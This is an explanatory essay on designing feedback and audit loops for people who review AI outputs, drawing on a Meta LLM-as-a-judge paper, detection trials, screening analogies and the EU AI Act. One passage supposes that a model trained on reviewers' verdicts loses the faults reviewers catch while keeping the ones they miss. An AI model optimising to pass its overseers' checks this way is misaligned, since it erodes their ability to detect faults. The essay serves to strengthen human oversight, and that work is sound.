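Luo and Gao (2026), two Meta employees, give the fullest account of feedback for people who review AI outputs at work. Their paper, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describes how the company checks AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Reviewers need each business's own information to judge an answer, because "We can deliver in three days" may be true for one shop and false for another. If a conversation fails, the reviewer must also decide whether the agent made a mistake or the business had never supplied the necessary facts.

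For each sampled conversation, an AI judge and a human reviewer give separate verdicts, and the human does not see the judge's. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning. Top reviewers then audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. The process resembles breast screening with a blinded second reading and arbitration, except that one of the two readers is software.

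Disagreements also serve as feedback. Depending on the cause, the team may correct the human reviewer, rewrite an unclear guideline or change the judge. The team adds settled cases to a collection with known answers, and uses them in reviewer tests every two weeks and as unannounced seeded cases.

Luo and Gao measure accuracy by what they call the net detection rate. This is the share of true cases that a reviewer detects minus the share of other cases that she flags by mistake. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and someone who guesses scores 0. The experts who checked the teaching-video judge would score 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. The measure also shows how much a reviewer's errors blur the statistics that depend on her:

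observed rate = false-alarm rate + net detection rate × true rate

With those experts' figures, reviewers would flag 11.7% of outputs if 5% were faulty (0.10 + 0.34 × 0.05), and 13.4% if 10% were faulty. A developer who watched only the flagged share would hardly notice that the fault rate had doubled.

When auditors first checked the AI judge this way, it scored −0.02 at detecting failures that were the agent's own fault, no better than guessing. The judge had been in use for over a year, and the measures for its separate parts had looked acceptable.

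Over the next four and a half months, the same auditors tracked the judge and the human reviewers on one agent in one region. The table shows the changes in net detection rate. The reviewers' gains can be calculated from the other columns and match the range that Luo and Gao report.

| What the reviewer had to detect | Judge's gain | Reviewers' gain | Reviewers' lead at the start | Reviewers' lead at the end |
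|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent failed at something it could have done | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| The conversation failed | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| The agent fully resolved the request | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| The business had not supplied the information | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Both improved on all four tasks. A gain of 0.11 could mean, for example, that reviewers caught 11 more of every 100 failures without raising more false alarms. If individual reviewers really improved that much, the effect would be larger than most of the radiology trials found.

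But Luo and Gao rightly claim no causal effect. During those months the team revised the guidelines, released new versions of the judge, trained reviewers and changed the sample that auditors checked. People and software also shared guidelines, disagreement reviews and reference answers. No comparison group of reviewers worked without the loop, so nobody can tell which of these changes raised the scores, or whether the scores would have risen somewhat anyway.

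The reviewers' average may also have risen without anyone learning. The fortnightly tests led the team to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. If the team moved weaker reviewers to other work, that alone could have raised the average, as may have happened at Kaiser Permanente Colorado. A clearer guideline could also raise the average by bringing reviewers' answers closer to the auditors', even if no one became more perceptive.

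Luo and Gao describe two rapid recoveries that feedback seems more likely to have caused. After a drop in quality triggered an investigation, reviewers of one product went from detecting 58% of failed conversations to detecting 80%. On another product, detection of missing business information rose from 24% to 81%. Regression to the mean probably explains part of both gains, but the second seems too large for that alone.

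Scores for both people and software then stayed about level for another ten weeks, except that the software judge lost two-fifths of its gain at detecting missing information. After that, the human reviewers' verdicts fully matched the audit reference. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect. An audit would give the same result if the auditors had started to copy the verdicts they were supposed to check.

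The loop has a stronger claim to improving decisions than to improving reviewers. The paper compares how accurately people, the judge and the combined process decided whether an agent had completed its task:

| | Judge alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Second agent | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The combined process did best for both agents, which fits the evidence from double reading. But the paper gives no margins of error, and the experts who supplied the reference answers revised some of them during the disagreement reviews.

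### Trials of feedback on AI-made text and faces

Few controlled trials have tested whether feedback helps people judge if AI outputs are correct or safe. In the closest trials, people learn to tell AI-generated text from human writing, or AI-generated faces from real ones. This is a different skill, since an AI-written answer can be correct, but it also involves judging AI outputs against a known truth.

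Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested case-level feedback with 254 Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. Each participant saw 17 pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair written by a person and the other by the language model GPT-4o in the same style. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after every pair or to receive only their overall results at the end.

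Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without. Only the participants with feedback improved as they went along. If the trend was steady, their accuracy rose from about 55% on the first pair to about 75% on the last, although results for individual pairs varied a lot.

The feedback showed which text was human and which was AI but gave no reasons, so participants had to work out what to look for. They tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one, and feedback seems to have helped mainly by showing that this rule was unreliable. Participants without feedback relied on it much more. A few of them were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they stuck to a mistaken strategy, while nobody in the feedback group did that badly.

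People without feedback were also more likely to be wrong when they felt more confident, but this pattern disappeared with feedback. If reviewers get no feedback, an organisation that uses their confidence to decide which verdicts need a second opinion would double-check the wrong ones.

Practice is unlikely to have the same effect if people aren't told the right answers. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites a finding by Chein and colleagues that people who had seen more mixed human and AI content online were no better at telling the two apart. Milička and colleagues describe an older experiment in which brief training with labelled examples helped, but written instructions and side-by-side comparisons had no significant effect.

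Results for faces are less encouraging. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson. It pointed out typical flaws, such as an odd hairline or a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then gave people ten practice faces with feedback. The researchers tried it on ordinary people and on "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The table gives the share of fake faces that each group identified:

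| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

Training only raised ordinary people from below chance to chance level at spotting fake faces. Without training, they judged fake faces to be real more often than genuine photographs, while those who were trained called real and fake faces fake about equally often. Only the trained super-recognisers could reliably tell the two apart. When ordinary people saw a real and a fake face side by side, training raised their accuracy from 42% to 48%, which is still no better than chance.

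The trained and untrained participants were also separate samples rather than one group divided at random. A randomised trial with 184 people, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found a much smaller benefit. After a short lesson, the trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the control group. They became better at spotting fake faces but worse at recognising real ones, so part of the change probably came from greater suspicion, as with the radiologists in Vietnam who practised on one kind of tumour.

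Results from earlier experiments also conflict. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes one in which people scored 48.2% without training and 59% after learning about common flaws. They also received feedback throughout the test, according to Gray and colleagues. In another study that Gray and colleagues cite, three kinds of training left people scoring around 60%, not significantly better than an untrained group. None of the trials with good results separated the effect of explanation from that of practice with answers, so these trials don't show which of the two a reviewer needs.

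### New models and later months

A radiologist who learns to recognise a subtle tumour can use that knowledge for decades because tumours do not change from year to year, but AI models do, so knowledge of their flaws can go out of date. An odd hairline, for example, identifies a generated face only until developers build a generator that draws hair properly. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes a study in which people were better at telling real faces from the output of older generators than from that of newer ones. Milička and colleagues cite a similar decline in accuracy for text between two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

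These trials did not test whether training on one model helps people judge the next. Milička and colleagues used only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Gray and colleagues used only one face generator. Their participants may have learned general habits, such as distrusting a first impression, or only the quirks of one system.

Lessons about the rules should last longer than lessons about a particular model. A reviewer who learns how a company defines its emissions can apply that to figures from any model, as long as the definition stays the same, while knowing that one model tends to confuse two columns may be useless after the next update. The workers in Beck's experiment did worst on errors that required an understanding of the rules, so they may also have needed lessons about the rules most. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment did not include any teaching.

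There is even less evidence on how long any improvement lasts. Milička's participants did all their pairs in one sitting, and Gray's took the test straight after a five-minute lesson. Neither group was retested weeks later. The Meta audit covered several months, and the reviewers roughly kept their gains through the ten-week plateau, but they were still receiving tests and corrections. The audit therefore cannot show how they would have done if the feedback had stopped.

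## What feedback loop does the evidence support for people who judge AI outputs?

No trial has tested a complete feedback loop for people who review AI outputs, but reasonable evidence supports several of its parts. A second reviewer can judge a random sample of outputs blind, and an arbitrator can settle disagreements, sometimes finding the second reviewer wrong rather than the first. Supervisors can also mix in outputs with known faults, then explain the correct answers to reviewers case by case. We don't yet know whether combining these parts would make reviewers more accurate, or how long any improvement would last.

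### What carries over from breast screening

Screening readers can check their verdicts against biopsies and later diagnoses. Many people who review AI outputs have nothing comparable, but some of the radiology findings still apply because they follow from arithmetic. A disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, two people can miss the same fault, and an error rate based on a handful of faults is imprecise. The findings on blinding probably apply too, because people outside radiology also follow advice they can see.

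The benefits of arbitration are less certain to carry over to judging AI outputs. English arbitrators are experienced readers, and few of the women they decide not to recall turn out to have cancer by the next screening round. Someone who arbitrates a dispute over a chatbot's reply may only be adding a third opinion.

AI models change within months, so reviewers' accuracy figures go out of date along with the lessons. Luo and Gao advise measuring accuracy again after any change to the product, its users, the guidelines, the model, or the way experts set the reference answers. An English screening service with few cancers can pool three years of data. A team reviewing AI outputs needs more cases per month instead, because three years of its data would cover several models.

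A further difference has no counterpart in radiology. Tumours don't adapt to what readers overlook, but developers may train a model on reviewers' verdicts, rewarding the outputs that reviewers approve. This could remove the faults that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones, and a model produces 50 of each in 10,000 outputs. After training, 5 obvious and 45 subtle faults remain:

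| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 100 | 50 |
| Faults that reviewers flag | 50 | 9 |
| Reviewers' sensitivity | 50% | 18% |

The developer would see flagged faults fall by 82%, although real faults had only halved. The reviewers' sensitivity would have dropped sharply without anyone becoming less careful. A second reviewer with the same weaknesses would help little. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why output review needs checks from outside the review team even more than radiology does.

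Finally, some verdicts concern values, which no test can settle. Screening involves one value judgement, about how many false alarms to accept to find one more cancer. Services handle it by setting a policy on recall rates, and an organisation can likewise decide how cautious its reviewers should be. But it should not tell a reviewer she was wrong to weigh the harms differently before the policy existed.

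### Sorting verdicts by how someone can settle them

An organisation should sort its verdicts before it designs any feedback:

| Kind of verdict | Example | Best reference standard | Useful feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Does this figure match the company's report? | A document, a calculation or a working test | The right answer and the evidence for it |
| Expert consensus only | Was this reply to a distressed teenager harmful? | Experts who judge separately, then discuss | The panel's verdict, its reasons and how divided it was |
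| Lasting disagreement | Which research proposal is more valuable? | None for the overall verdict | Corrections of misread facts or rules |

One verdict can involve all three. A reviewer who assesses an answer about immigration may have to check a statistic, apply a company policy and decide whether the tone is fair. If she gives a single score and a colleague disagrees with it, nobody can tell which part they disagree about. Luo and Gao's system at Meta therefore uses narrower questions, such as whether the agent invented a fact or skipped a step in the business's procedure. Reviewers can then get feedback on the statistic even if they still disagree about the tone.

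When informed people still disagree, the organisation can keep every verdict and report how many people gave each one. Treating the majority as right and correcting everyone else would raise agreement only by teaching people to conform.

### A design for 10,000 verdicts a month

Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 500 outputs a month, and the verdicts are checkable or experts can usually agree on them. Suppose also that 2% of the outputs are faulty, and that each reviewer catches 70% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. The 70% may be too high, since teachers who checked an AI judge in a study by Dong and colleagues caught only 44% of planted errors. Even at 70%, the reviewers would miss 60 of the month's 200 faults.

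| Part of the loop | Amount per month | Evidence for it | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second judgement of a random sample | 1,000 outputs | Second readers copy verdicts they can see, and hand-picked cases give no error rate | How much blinding matters for AI outputs |
| Arbitration | About 100 disagreements | Arbitration cut false alarms in English screening | Whether arbitrators recognise subtle faults in AI outputs |
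| Expert check of outputs that both reviewers passed | 200 outputs | Two readers often miss the same cases | Whether experts see what reviewers don't |
| Seeded cases | 10 faulty and 10 sound per reviewer | They measure sensitivity directly, and more frequent targets raised detection in experiments | Whether reviewers treat them like ordinary work |
| Explained answers to individual cases | Every settled case, within a few days | Right answers helped people detect AI-written text, and explained mammograms improved some test scores | Whether speed matters and whether gains last |
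| Separate test | 60 outputs per reviewer each quarter | Scores can rise because people get used to the practice material | Whether test scores predict ordinary work |

The test adds 400 judgements a month when spread over the quarter. The whole design adds about 2,100 a month, or 21% of the reviewers' normal workload, and the experts' judgements will take longer than most. This is still far less work than having two people judge everything.

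### What the random sample can measure

Software picks the 1,000 outputs at random and puts them into another reviewer's ordinary work. She sees no earlier verdict and doesn't know that anyone has already judged them. If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the average result looks like this:

| | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag it | 10 | 2 |
| Only one flags it | 8 | 93 |
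| Neither flags it | 2 | 885 |

The sample does little to improve that month's decisions. First reviewers miss 60 faults in the whole month. About six of those are among the 20 faults in the sample, and second reviewers catch about four of the six. An organisation that mainly wants to correct decisions should have two people judge the outputs where an error would do most harm. It should keep those cases out of the error rate, because they are not a random sample.

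Even as a measurement, 20 faults are not many. If the first reviewers caught 17 of them, their measured sensitivity would be 85%, with this margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.16

The square root gives the typical chance variation in a percentage based on 20 cases. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that should cover the true value about 95% of the time. Here the margin is 16 percentage points, so the range would run from 69% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 64% to 95%.

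Faults that both reviewers missed are harder to account for because nobody knows how many there are. Suppose an expert checks 200 of the 887 outputs that both reviewers passed and finds no faults. By a common rule of thumb, when a check of n items finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. Here that is 1.5%, or about 13 faults among the 887. The first reviewers correctly flagged 14 of the 18 known faults (78%), but if there were 13 more, their share would fall to 14 of 31 (45%).

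If the verdicts can be checked, automated tests or a search of the source documents may narrow that range with little effort. Otherwise, the organisation can combine several months of expert checks, provided the model and the rules haven't changed during that time.

Reviewers' error rates also affect what an organisation can conclude about its AI system. Luo and Gao's formula, rearranged, estimates the true share of faulty outputs from the share that reviewers flag:

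true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ net detection rate

Here the net detection rate is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Reviewers would flag 6.3% of outputs, which gives a fault rate of (0.063 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 = 2%. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 6% rather than 5%, the true fault rate would be only about 0.5% for the same share of flagged outputs. When faults are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make a system look four times better or worse than it is.

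Dividing by the net detection rate also magnifies the chance variation in the flagged share. The margin of error grows by about half at a rate of 0.65 and nearly triples at 0.34, the rate Dong's teachers achieved. Training reviewers to be more accurate would therefore make every later statistic about the system more precise, a benefit that a count of corrected cases would leave out.

### Seeded cases and the separate test

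The organisation knows where the seeded faults are, so it can count every one that reviewers miss. With 200 seeded faults a month across the team, a measured sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because the verdicts come in groups of ten from the same reviewer. For a single reviewer with ten seeded faults, the margin is 28 points, so supervisors should not rank people on one month's results.

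The seeded cases include ten sound outputs so that a reviewer who recognises a seeded case can't assume it is faulty. The sound outputs also show whether she has become too suspicious. Together, the seeded cases raise the share of faulty outputs in her work from 2% to about 4%, which may make her slightly more alert to the real faults. That is welcome, but her measured sensitivity may therefore not apply to work without seeded cases.

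Good seeded faults are hard to make. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI judge's scores but later excluded eight, because the experts had no clear consensus on them or because judging them required knowledge from outside the video. Reviewers would rightly resent being marked wrong on such cases, so experts should check each seeded fault first. Real faults from past outputs are better than invented ones, which may be unusually easy to see. User complaints can supply some real faults but not an error rate, since few users give feedback and a small group may provide most of it.

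Once a reviewer has seen the explained answer to a case, her next verdict on it may show only that she remembers the answer. The organisation therefore needs a separate set of test cases that it never uses for teaching. Each quarter, every reviewer judges 30 faulty and 30 sound cases from this set, mixed into her ordinary work. Luo and Gao keep such a fixed set to test new versions of their AI judge. When the set is used to test people, about half the cases should come from the current model and half from older ones, so that the organisation can tell whether a reviewer has got worse or the faults have become harder to see.

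### Turning disagreements into lessons

The arbitrator should be free to decide that the first reviewer was wrong, that the second was, or that the rule was unclear. If the rule was unclear, the organisation should rewrite it rather than correct either reviewer.

An arbitrator's decisions are not yet reliable enough to teach from, though. The month's roughly 100 disagreements include only about eight real faults and 93 sound outputs. An arbitrator who is right 90% of the time would confirm seven or eight of the faults, but would also call about nine of the sound outputs faulty. More than half of the outputs she called faulty would be sound, and her reviewers would learn to flag outputs they had been right to pass.

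If a second expert had to confirm each one independently, with the same accuracy, only about 12% would be wrong. The figure would be higher if both experts found the same cases confusing. For checkable verdicts, a better safeguard is to teach only the cases where a document or test proves the answer. Reviewers should also be able to challenge a correction, and the arbitrator should be someone who did not make the original decision.

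The feedback should show reviewers the output again with the right verdict, where the fault is and why it counts as one. This is closer to the explained mammograms in Geller's trial than to the hour of statistics in Carney's, which did not reduce recalls. Supervisors should also include false alarms and some correct verdicts. Showing reviewers only the faults they missed could make them flag too much, as seems to have happened to the radiologists in Vietnam. But constantly confirming that sound outputs are sound may teach them to expect no faults, as in the laboratory experiments on rare targets.

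Feedback within a few days seems sensible because reviewers may still remember what they were thinking. No study described here compared quick feedback with the same feedback given later, so this is conjecture.

### When the reviewer works with an AI judge

If an AI judge also gives a verdict, the organisation can learn from how the reviewer responds to it. The Royal College of Radiologists included a table for this purpose in its 2026 draft standards for learning meetings:

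| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Both agree correctly | Possible human bias, such as overriding a correct AI result |
| AI wrong | Possible AI bias, which the radiologist overrides | Possible bias in both, such as missing the same abnormality |

The final standards have since been published, according to a notice from an NHS library, *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs), 2nd edition (2026)* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026). Their wording may differ from the draft.

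The College offers the table for classifying disagreements between radiologists and AI, but on a yes-or-no question only two of its four boxes contain disagreements. To find cases where both were wrong, an organisation also has to check verdicts on which they agreed, as the experts do in the design above.

The table also doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Suppose a reviewer marks an answer as wrong, sees that the AI judge approved it and switches to "correct". If the answer was wrong, the table shows an error by both and no record of her original correct verdict. The College's draft advises radiologists to form their own impression before they see the AI result. An organisation can go further and have the reviewer record a first verdict before the software shows her the AI's. It can then count how often the AI corrected her and how often it misled her.

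The draft's form for AI cases has a field for the software version. Recording the version matters even more in output review, because lessons on the faults that reviewers often miss in one version's outputs may be useless after an update. The College says its table is for teaching and should not become a score. That is sensible for cases that colleagues have volunteered, but an organisation can use the table's four boxes to calculate rates if the cases come from a random sample and experts have settled the answers.

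### How many faulty outputs a trial needs

Before an organisation relies on this feedback, it should test whether the feedback works. Suppose reviewers now catch 70% of faults and a useful programme would raise that to 80%. The number of faulty outputs that each group in a trial must judge is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The middle term measures how much the results in the two groups vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference to detect, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many cases.

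The formula treats every verdict as independent, which would be true if 290 different people each judged one output. But verdicts from one person resemble each other, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful throughout. If each reviewer judges 30 faulty outputs and her verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises to:

290 × (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 710

The 29 is the number of other verdicts by the same person. If each reviewer gives 30 verdicts, the trial needs 24 reviewers per group. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and at 0.10 the trial would need 38 reviewers per group. An organisation can estimate its own correlation from past seeded cases before it sets the trial's size.

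| Change to detect | Outputs per group | Reviewers per group, judging 30 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity rises from 70% to 80% | 710 faulty | 24 |
| Sensitivity rises from 70% to 75% | 3,050 faulty | 102 |
| False alarms rise from 5% to 10% | 1,060 sound | 36 |

A trial with 24 reviewers per group might therefore show that feedback helps people find faults but not that it doubles their false alarms. Thirty-six per group would be enough to detect both effects. It would also be enough for the first row if the researchers compared three groups and set a stricter threshold to allow for the three comparisons, which requires about 32 per group.

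The team of 20 in the example is too small to run such a trial alone, because with a correlation of 0.05 each group needs at least 15 people, however many outputs each person judges. Adjusting for each person's pre-trial score would help somewhat, but several organisations would probably still have to work together.

A ten-point gain is also optimistic. People in Milička's experiment improved by about that much when given the correct answers, but they were learning to recognise AI-written text in a single sitting. Across medicine, the median improvement from audit feedback was 2.7 points.

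### A staggered trial of feedback

The trial could randomly assign 108 reviewers to three groups of 36 that start feedback at different times:

| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–5 | Months 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No feedback | Case-level feedback | No feedback |
| Group B | No feedback | Audit feedback | Case-level feedback |
| Group C | No feedback | No feedback | Case-level feedback |

The main comparison is in months 3 to 5, when the groups differ only in their feedback. Group A receives cases with explanations, while Group B receives its sensitivity and false-alarm rate alongside those of colleagues. Everyone judges the same number of seeded cases, so neither extra practice nor a higher share of faults can explain a difference between the groups.

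In months 6 to 8, Group A shows whether an improvement lasts after the feedback stops. Groups B and C begin case-level feedback later, perhaps when a new model is in use. If they also improve, the result is less likely to depend on one model or one set of faults. Everyone eventually receives case-level feedback, which may make supervisors and reviewers more willing to take part.

At the end of months 2, 5 and 8, each reviewer judges 30 faulty and 30 sound outputs from the separate test collection, mixed into ordinary work. Half of the faults should be kinds the feedback covered and half should be new kinds, including some from a newer model. With 36 reviewers judging 15 new faults each, the trial could barely detect a ten-point difference on those faults alone.

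These outcomes separate several effects that a single accuracy score would combine. If Group A finds more faults but also flags more outputs that have none, its reviewers may only have become more suspicious. If they improve on familiar faults but not new ones, they have learned something useful but narrow, and the organisation will have to keep training them as models change.

The trial should also avoid the problems that spoiled earlier studies. Researchers should analyze all reviewers in their originally assigned groups, including those who stop reading the feedback or move to other work. Carney's trial lost most of its participants, and Meta moved reviewers to different work while measuring the team's accuracy. Supervisors should introduce any new guideline in all three groups on the same day. The experts who settle the test answers should not know which group a reviewer belongs to.

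If reviewers sit together and discuss their cases, the control group will hear some of the lessons too. Researchers could reduce this by assigning whole teams to each kind of feedback, but they would then need more reviewers because results within a team are correlated.

### How the loop could mislead its owners

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded cases. An old product name, an unfamiliar style or a fault that is too neat could give one away, and a reviewer who suspects a test will probably look harder. Her measured sensitivity would then rise while her ordinary work stayed the same. The organisation can check for this by comparing how often reviewers catch seeded faults and natural faults of similar difficulty. With about 20 natural faults a month in the random sample, noticing a gap of ten to fifteen percentage points would take roughly six months. Supervisors can also retire seeded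 cases after use and avoid basing pay or dismissal on the scores, because that would give reviewers a reason to share tips on spotting seeded cases.

Agreement is another misleading sign of success. After Dong's teachers saw the AI judge's comments, their agreement with each other rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average error on the five-point scale also seemed to fall by 0.14 points, but one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. When the reference came only from scores the teachers gave before seeing those comments, the error fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points. Nobody rescored the videos without AI help, so some of the remaining gain may come from a second viewing.

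Agreement can also fall when reviewers improve. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, two reviewers who pass every output agree perfectly but catch none of the faults. If each then independently catches half of the faults, they will disagree on about ten outputs. Luo and Gao make the same point and use agreement only to look for problems.

The hardest errors to notice are those the expert arbitrators make. If they misunderstand a rule, they will correct reviewers who had it right. If they also write the test answers, scores will rise as the mistake spreads. Different experts should therefore settle the test cases from the documents, without seeing the arbitrators' decisions. Evidence from outside the organisation is better still, such as a failure in code that everyone approved or a customer's proof that the advice was wrong. When verdicts rest on expert consensus alone, such evidence may never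 arrive, and a rising score then shows only that reviewers agree more with the experts.

### A two-person rule in European law

European law will soon require a second human verdict on matches made by remote biometric identification systems. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

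The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027, under a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Lawmakers wanted to protect people from the consequences of a wrong match, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* explains. Requiring two confirmations should help with that, but it should also increase the number of missed matches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If they work independently, they will both confirm only 1% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. If one checker rejects a true match, there is no arbitrator to overturn the rejection.

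Most of that protection disappears if the second checker copies the first. If in half of the cases she accepts the first checker's confirmation without looking, 5.5% of false matches will get through instead of 1%. Article 14 requires the two checks to be separate but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first verdict. The evidence from screening suggests hiding it. One of the two checkers may be the system's operator, who may be inclined to accept a match if she has already seen why the software chose it.

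According to Mishcon de Reya, the system's logs must identify the people who verified each result. Such logs would prove that two people had confirmed a match, but not that either had examined it properly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. Seeding false matches would be a fairly cheap way to test whether it works. An organisation could give the checkers pairs of similar faces that it knows belong to different people, and count how many pairs both checkers confirm.
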